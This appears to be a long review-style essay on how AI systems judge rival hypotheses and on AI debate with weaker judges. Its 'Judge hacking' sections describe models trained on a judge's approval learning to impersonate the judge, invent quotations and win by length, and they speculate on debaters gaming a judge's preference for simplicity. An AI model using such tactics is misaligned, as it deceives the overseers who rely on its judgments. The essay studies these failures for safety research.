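To test whether the ratings track accuracy, Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist questions from the hardest part of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. They grouped its answers into bands of 50 rating points and found that answers in higher bands were more often correct. To account for differences in difficulty, they also had Gemini answer each question 32 times without the rest of the system. Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time.

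This is good evidence that the ratings are informative about correctness when a question has one right answer. But a judge can do well on GPQA by judging only correctness, so the test provides little evidence about how Co-Scientist weighs correctness against novelty or usefulness.

The reviews that feed the ranking were much less accurate. When they scored one correct and one incorrect GPQA hypothesis, the correct one got the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test, in which the system had to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers, the figure was 52% for ordinary reviews and 60% for reviews that drew on the recurring criticisms.

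Gottweis and colleagues ran 2,000 matches in both orders and found that, with a simple comparison prompt, one version of Gemini tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second. Prompting it to simulate a debate almost removed this tendency, which is an improvement because a judge who scores a trade-off has to give the same verdict in either order. Debate prompting also led to more correct choices in 1,800 matches between highly rated hypotheses. An organiser could test whether emphasis affects verdicts by writing up the same hypothesis twice, once stressing its originality and once its soundness, and checking whether both versions win the same matches.

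Other results show that the hypotheses improved only if the ratings are accurate. Over 203 research goals, ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist worked, and on 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses were eventually rated higher than those of other models. But Co-Scientist was judging its own hypotheses. When experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 of those 15 goals, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the top. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

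### Laboratory results

The laboratory tests are more impressive, but they weren't designed to test the judging. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists reviewed 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked suggestions for reusing existing drugs and chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three of the top suggestions, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

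Co-Scientist's explanation of why KIRA6 should work did less well. It argued that the drug would be especially effective against cells with a mutation called FLT3-ITD, because they make protein quickly and are already under stress. It proposed testing this on MOLM-13 cells, which have the mutation. These are the doses that halved cell growth or survival, so a lower figure means a stronger effect:

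| Cells | Dose of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |

The cells specified in the hypothesis needed the highest dose, almost ten times as much as non-leukaemic cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the drug may work best on more primitive leukaemia cells. The experiment therefore supports the choice of drug more than the reasoning behind it, and a judge who counted the result as a success for the whole hypothesis would give it too much credit.

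In a second project, experts chose three top-ranked targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. The third project is the best evidence for the ranking, because Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published. They had found how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread among many species of bacteria. In two days, Co-Scientist produced the hypothesis that these pieces of DNA use the tails of many different viruses.

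That is one question, though, and the researchers who posed it already knew it had a good answer. In the drug and liver projects, experts made the final selection from the top-ranked hypotheses. To learn whether the ranking helped, someone would have to also test a random sample of low-ranked hypotheses and compare the success rates.

### Ranking again after the experiment

In *CytoCoScientist*, Huo, Pang and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about ranking ideas in advance, citing earlier work to argue that higher-ranked ideas don't reliably turn out better when carried out. Their system runs its own analyses of biological data and uses the results to revise its rankings, so new evidence can change the rank of an old hypothesis even if nobody has edited it. The system also decides separately which candidate to develop next and what criticism should guide the changes to it, two decisions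 that Co-Scientist's matches tend to combine.

Another check determines whether a result can count as evidence. In a study of lung cancer survival, the system rejected a higher-scoring method because the method was poorly calibrated, and built another. In a study of acute aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, it withdrew a claim that its later analysis didn't support.

A gene called TOP2A can appear more active in a tissue sample because certain cells are using it more, or because the sample contains a different mix of cells. CytoCoScientist separated these two effects in lymph nodes from patients with oesophageal cancer. It found that memory B cells, a type of immune cell, were using the gene more even as their share of the sample fell. Because it could distinguish the explanations with further analysis, it didn't need to decide how much simplicity or scope should count.

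Huo and colleagues report successes for the system as a whole, such as 4.7% less error than the best existing method on a benchmark for cleaning up gene-activity data. These results don't isolate the contribution of its rankings.

### Two systems with explicit weights

Some researchers have written down how their systems combine criteria. Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026), in *EO-Agents*, built a system that looks for pairs of NASA datasets worth studying together. One of its 160 hypotheses is that magnetic irregularities beneath the Antarctic ice predict how much friction slows its flow. Before the system writes any hypotheses, a language model grades 200 pairs of datasets from 1 to 5 for plausibility and novelty, and the program picks the best 40 in this order:

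1. Plausibility 5 and novelty 3 or more.
2. Plausibility 4 and novelty 4 or more.
3. Plausibility 5 and novelty 2.

Within each group, it orders the pairs by a score that weights plausibility at 55% and novelty at 45%. Every pair in a group has the same plausibility, so this trade-off doesn't affect the order within a group. The weights matter only if the three groups contain fewer than 40 pairs.

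The order of the groups determines how much plausibility counts against novelty. A pair graded 5 for plausibility and 3 for novelty comes before one graded 4 and 5, so one point of plausibility outweighs two points of novelty. But a pair graded 4 and 4 comes before one graded 5 and 2, so in that case two points of novelty outweigh one of plausibility. This could be sensible if novelty matters a lot up to a moderate level and little beyond it. Ghazanfari and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a rule precise enough for readers to see this difference.

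A fixed rule still depends on the grades that go into it. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the pairs, write the hypotheses and judge them, in every combination of roles. GPT-5.2 gave 49 of the 200 pairs a plausibility of at least 4 and a novelty of at least 3, while Claude did so for only 18. Each model then judged all 160 hypotheses twice, once with descriptions of the datasets and once without, for 640 judgments in total.

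The choice of judge accounted for 25.1% of the variation in importance scores, while the choice of models for the other two roles together accounted for 0.34%. On average, GPT-5.2 scored importance about 0.6 points higher than Claude. The descriptions affected scores for tractability, meaning how ready a study is to carry out, more than the judge did. They lowered the average from 3.94 to 3.36, presumably because a plan looks easier before anyone examines the data it needs.

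Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that a single judge's scores are unreliable but its rankings are stable, because 159 of the 160 hypotheses moved by no more than 2 points on any criterion. But 2 points is half the range of a 1-to-5 scale, enough to move a hypothesis from the middle to the top. Without the descriptions, the two judges' scores for importance had a correlation of only 0.35 (1 would be perfect agreement), much lower than it would be if their rankings were similar.

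An older system took its weights from known answers. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, introduced IBE-Eval, which chooses between two possible causes or effects of an everyday event. A language model writes an explanation for each, as a chain of if-then steps, and IBE-Eval measures four properties:

- Consistency is whether a logic program can prove the conclusion from the explanation.
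- Parsimony is how few steps the proof needs and how few new nouns the explanation introduces.
- Coherence is how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part.
- Uncertainty is how much the explanation hedges, with words such as "probably".

Dalal and colleagues set the weights by linear regression, choosing the combination that best predicted the correct answers in a small set of training examples. This is the kind of justification that Norton's view calls for, since the weights rest on a track record in a particular subject. The table shows how accuracy rose as they added each measure, for explanations by GPT-3.5 on one of their two sets of questions:

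| Measures in use | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% |
| Adding number of steps | 67% |
| Adding new nouns | 70% |
| Adding coherence | 73% |
| Adding uncertainty | 77% |
| *GPT-3.5 as judge* | 59% |
| *People* | 95% |

Consistency was almost useless by itself, because the models could write a logically valid explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Simplicity helped identify the right answer, because explanations of wrong answers tended to need more steps and more new ideas. IBE-Eval's judgments also correlated more strongly with human judgments than GPT-3.5's did (0.64 against 0.31), although the human judges were the paper's own authors.

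These weights would probably be unreliable in a debate. The strongest single predictor was hedging, which worked because the models wrote more cautiously when explaining a weak answer. A debater who wants to win can delete every "probably", while an honest opponent who admits some doubt would lose points. Debaters could also change the number of steps and nouns without changing the underlying explanation.

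### Finding the simplest explanation

IBE-Eval measured the simplicity of explanations that models had already written. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether models can find the simplest explanation themselves. They generated more than 2,000 puzzles about invented creatures, so that models couldn't rely on knowledge of real animals. Each puzzle gives some of the facts about how the creatures are related, and the model has to propose hypotheses that would explain a list of observations.

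With real animals, a puzzle might include the facts that rats and squirrels are rodents, and that two particular rats and one squirrel are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains all three observations. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together explain them too, but that takes two hypotheses instead of one. Sun and Saparov score an answer's quality by dividing the average number of times its hypotheses are used to explain the observations by the same average for the simplest answer. The single hypothesis is used three times, and the two in the pair are used an average of 1.5 times each, so the pair scores 0.5. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero.

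When a puzzle had one missing fact and a single level of categories, every model tested in this part of the study was right more than 80% of the time. With several missing facts, most of them fell below 50% once there was a second level. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and o3, nearly always explained all the observations in the easier puzzles, but they found the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and the gap remained as the puzzles grew harder. Some models repeated the observations as hypotheses, which fits the evidence without explaining it.

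This weakness differs from the one Lombrozo found in her students, who leaned too far towards a single cause. It matters for debate because a judge can reward a simple explanation only if a debater thinks of it. But the benchmark gives credit for simplicity only when an explanation fits perfectly, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can decide when a simpler explanation is worth a small loss of fit.

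### Asking a model or measuring it

Researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to each hypothesis instead of asking it which one is best. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, compared the two methods on 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, they used a background summary, the research question, the paper's own hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives.

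A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Rajwal and colleagues fed it the background and the question, followed by one hypothesis, and calculated:

score = average of −log(probability of each token in the hypothesis, given everything before it)

A lower score means that the model assigned the wording a higher probability. The researchers computed the scores with seven models small enough to run on their own computers, and compared the results with GPT-5's ranked list of the five most plausible hypotheses.

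| Method | Paper's hypothesis first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 6% | 31% |
| Asking GPT-5 | 17% | 42% |
| Measuring the seven small models (average) | 33% | 62% |

One model with only a billion parameters reached 53% with a variant of the score, but Rajwal and colleagues warn that they chose this combination, the best of 14, after seeing the results.

They also report that GPT-5 preferred the paper's hypothesis to an alternative in only 37.4% of pairs, which they describe as worse than random ordering. The figure is misleading because GPT-5 listed only five of the 16 hypotheses, and the paper's hypothesis was ranked last of all 16 whenever it was missing from the list. Random guessing scored the same way would get about 27%, so GPT-5 did better than chance, though still much worse than the small models.

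Rajwal and colleagues call their method likelihood-based, but the likelihood in Bayes' rule is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Their score instead reflects the probability of the hypothesis's wording given the background, so a well-written hypothesis can beat a clumsy one for reasons unrelated to science. They accept that the papers' hypotheses may simply have been more fluent than the alternatives. They also tried only one prompt and one prompted model, which is now more than a year old.

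The clear advantage of using a score like this as a judge would be that the same model always gives the same text the same number, and no debater's speech can change it. But nobody can say how much of the number reflects simplicity, coherence or good prose, so nobody could defend it to the losing side. A debater who could submit several wordings would also have a strong incentive to find the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

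### Choosing between research proposals

The tests with published hypotheses and multiple-choice questions all had an answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used a task without one in *TASTE*. They asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sixty percent is about 55 pairs, and tossing a coin would match at least that many labels about one time in 25.

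Kuhn pointed out that competent scientists can weigh the same criteria differently. People match the labels only about three times in four, so some of a model's supposed mistakes may be defensible choices, and we can't tell which from the labels. Differences in weighing don't explain why models do so much worse than people, or why newer models haven't caught up. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports Sarah Wang's November rerun of the test, in which two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

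## Experiments with AI debaters and weaker judges

In early debate experiments such as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, so debate could help just by showing the judge passages from it. Several experiments from 2026 gave the debaters no hidden text, so any benefit to the judge had to come from the arguments themselves.

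### The same debates before people and models

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for research into them and decided they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence both before and after reading the debate. The experiments with people produced 507 decisions.

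In the main experiment, 92 people each read one debate. Beforehand, 38 (41.3%) had the right answer, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Nineteen people corrected a mistake and four gave up a right answer. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, who might be defending either statement. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a simpler setting, where people who had seen a model's answer became more confident in it after researching it online, even when it was wrong.

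The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). But these judges started below 50% accuracy, and their 53 right answers out of 92 after debate aren't clearly better than guessing, or than the 39 out of 80 after consultancy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects mistakes than that it makes people reliable judges.

Results for models were mixed:

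| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss falls just short of significance (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had less to gain than people did.

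### Judges who start from opposite beliefs

Simpson's jurors disagreed partly because they came to court with different views of the police. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps judges who start that far apart. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims from a set of 121. One claim, for instance, was that home-made cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The table shows accuracy before and after, over 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

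| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven percentage points from debate. Debate clearly beat consultancy for the mainstream judges, but the difference for the sceptics could be due to chance. Much of the harm from consultancy came from consultants who talked judges out of correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates, presumably because the second debater gave them reasons to keep it.

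This is encouraging for disputes in which the evidence is strong enough to outweigh a judge's starting belief. It is less relevant when two explanations fit the evidence about equally well, because the verdict then depends on that starting belief. Equal accuracy also does not show that the two groups agreed, since they may have been right about different claims.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on models, instructing some to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After reading the debates, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief fell from 13% accuracy to 8%, while copies with a true belief rose from 91% to 93%. The same debates thus moved judges slightly further toward the side they already favored, much like the coherence shifts that Holyoak and Simon found in people. Other models were easier to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro,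 for example, rose from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. These results may partly reflect obedience, because each model was instructed to answer from its assigned point of view as well as to change its mind for good reasons.

### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how judges who gain from debate differ from those who don't. In their experiments, one model answers a programming or logic problem and defends its answer. A critic, a copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. Consultancy is the same setup without the critic.

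They measured success by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, with 100 as a perfect score. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked (consultancy) | Judge checked (debate) |
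|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three rows, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the objections without testing them. These two differences occurred in the same pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the two larger Qwen models was 7.3 points instead of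 14.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which a judge rejected a faulty program after checking a critic's objection. The program had to build a branching diagram with n points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. It rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge was told the true minimum and given an example with three points and a total of 3, when the smallest possible total is 5. The judge then worked out the minimum, traced the example and rejected the program.

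In one case where debate failed, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection without looking at the program. It replied with a table in which the program treated zero as a special case, but the code contained no such case.

Rebuttals after the opening statements rarely changed the verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they saw the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Elasky and colleagues later added tests on mathematics and still concluded that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough.

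A judge comparing explanations can test some criticisms this way, but not a bare claim that one virtue matters more than another. If Elasky and colleagues are right about why debate helps, it should help least with such claims.

### Judge hacking

A debater trained to win may learn what persuades a particular judge instead of what is true. Researchers call this judge hacking, and tests with untrained debaters can't reveal it.

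In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker judge approved its answers. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. When the solver trained alone, the judge approved more answers while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. It did so in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

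Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain from adding the critic, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

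The critic learned to hack the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote ever longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge until it could hardly solve the problems itself, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made this weak judge more reliable, so rebuttals can help in training even if they rarely change a capable judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

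A more capable judge also helps, though not enough. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with a judge's approval as the only reward and no opponent. One judge's approval rate on unseen problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less by the end. Even the best judge, however, approved about half of the wrong answers late in training. One of these answers was right until its last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

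### Learning which virtue a judge favours

A debater could probably learn in the same way what kinds of explanation a judge prefers. This is an inference from the mathematics experiments, and no study seems to have tested it.

Suppose the simpler of two explanations is true in half of all cases, and the judge chooses it 90% of the time when it is true and 70% when it is false. A debater that always defends the simpler explanation wins 80% of its debates. A debater that always defends the true explanation wins 90% of the time when that is the simpler one and 30% when it isn't, or 60% overall. Training would therefore reward defending the simpler explanation whether or not it is true, even though the judge chooses the true explanation more often than chance.

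If someone else assigns the explanations, a debater can't always defend the simpler one, but it can still learn to make its own sound simple. It might count only the causes that its explanation leaves unexplained, or describe three events as parts of one process. With a judge who preferred scope, the same debater would learn to list every fact its explanation is relevant to.

Consistency doesn't protect a judge, because scoring trade-offs consistently requires stable weights, and debaters can learn stable weights more easily than changing ones. This can be useful if the weights are good, since a debater can then win by looking for explanations that deserve to win. It is dangerous when the weights don't track the truth or when a debater can inflate the grades. For example, a judge who is right to value simplicity can still misjudge it if the debater controls how the judge counts causes.

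### Juries of judges

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that diverse juries might reduce judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues set out to test this. A debater can exploit a single judge who always errs in the same direction, but if several judges err in different directions, a trick that fools one may not fool the majority.

The benefit of using several judges depends on how independent their errors are. If each judge is right 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 72% of the time with three judges and 80% with seven. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 65% of the time however many judges there are.

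Voting worked well with human judges. Carro and colleagues took judges who had read the same debate on their own and grouped them into 72 artificial trios. The majority was right in 43.1% of trios before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. They also tried weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one judge who was 95% confident could outvote two who were 40% and 45% confident. This raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighted voting was the most accurate method they tried, but after the debate it beat a simple majority by only two trios. When people discussed the debate in a group before answering again, their accuracy remained almost unchanged, at about 62%.

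With models as judges, debate produced no significant gain under either kind of voting, and seven judges did no better than three. During discussion, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models from three companies. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on an answer lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

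Carro and colleagues also looked at how often judges in the minority gave way during discussion:

| Panel | Minority was right | Minority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though judges with right answers had reported slightly more confidence. In mixed panels, judges gave up wrong answers more often. The difference between the two kinds of panel is statistically clear for panels of seven judges but not for panels of three. Judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so mixing models may not have caused the improvement. No humans took part, so the table doesn't show how a human minority would behave.

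Mixing models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes from one Qwen3 judge had error correlations of at least 0.94 on a difficult test, where 1 would mean identical mistakes. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries drawn from different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

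When the debate is about explanations, jurors would need to differ in what they value as well as in which company built them. Suppose one juror favours fit, one scope and one simplicity. A debater skilled at appealing to simplicity would win only one vote that way and would need a better explanation to win another. Nobody seems to have tested a jury chosen like this, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest that its members should vote before any discussion, since discussion can make them conform.

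A jury whose members each favour a different explanatory virtue still gives those virtues weights. If fit, scope and simplicity get one vote each, they count equally, and adding a second juror who favours simplicity gives it more weight. The organiser who picks the jurors therefore chooses the weights. The organiser also has to decide whether to combine grades by juror or by virtue, which can change the winner. A debater that trains against the same jury for long enough could also learn which two votes are easiest to get.

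### Disputes over facts and disputes over explanations

The main limit of this evidence is the kind of question researchers have asked. The answers to their questions are facts about technology or COVID-19, programs that pass or fail a test, patterns in a grid, and solutions to mathematics problems. No published experiment seems to have had two AI debaters accept the same evidence and dispute only what best explains it.

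One of Carro and colleagues' pairs of statements comes close to offering rival explanations of the same fact. Both statements imply that astronomers did not get a new image of a particular black hole in 2020. The true one gives the pandemic as the cause, and the false one adds a perceived lack of scientific progress, so the debaters could have argued about whether one cause was enough. But the rules required the debater with the false statement to argue from the belief that nobody can photograph a black hole, so the two sides disagreed about basic facts as well. The researchers wrote the statements and no specialist checked them, which would matter more if the two statements differed only in the causes they gave.

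Elasky and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that critics could help with research proposals by pointing out a hidden causal assumption or an outside factor that would distort an experiment's results. This seems plausible for flaws that a judge can recognise once someone points them out. It doesn't follow that critics would help a judge choose between two explanations without obvious flaws when one is simpler and the other fits the evidence more closely.

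Researchers could test this while still using questions with known answers. They could take disputes that later evidence settled, change the names so that models don't recognise the disputes, and show the debaters only the earlier evidence. The judge would see each pair of explanations several times, with the debaters stressing different virtues each time. The researchers could then measure how often the verdict changed and how often it was right.

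### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a form of debate that comes closer to Bayes' rule. One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims, and a second AI, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. They aim to handle obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one. If one step in a hundred is wrong and the estimator can't identify which, it can still give each step a 99% probability of being correct.

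This could make a trade-off between virtues easier to judge, because both debaters would have to turn their appeals to simplicity and fit into claims with probabilities. In the kitchen example, the debater defending the power cut might explain the missing hour by suggesting that the clock was still on summer time. It would then have started an hour fast, and a six-hour cut would leave it five hours slow. Suppose the estimator gives a 1 in 100 chance of a long power cut in any one week and a 1 in 20 chance that the clock was still on summer time. The chance of both is 1 in 2,000. If each of the three separate faults also has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in a million.

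If we ignore how long each fault lasted, the power cut is 500 times as probable as the faults. The two explanations would be equally probable only if each fault had a chance of about 1 in 13. The judge can now ask how often freezers fail and whether anyone changed the clock, and no longer has to decide whether an hour matters more than a coincidence.

The method can't supply figures that nobody has. The judges of the Rootclaim debate had to estimate how likely a laboratory leak was to surface at a market, and an estimator would face the same difficulty. If the judge can't check a probability, the AI estimating it could learn which figures the judge finds believable, which would be another form of judge hacking.

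Some claims about virtues have no probability. A debater who argues that "simplicity should count for more than fit here" would have to restate this as a factual claim before it could have one, such as that simpler explanations of household faults are usually right. Norton would consider whether that factual claim is true to be the right question anyway. But if a virtue makes an explanation more satisfying without making it more probable, the estimator has nothing to estimate. The probabilities also wouldn't cover an explanation that neither side had offered.

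Experience with the method is limited. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete working version, using language models and reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still present the result as a study of misaligned incentives.
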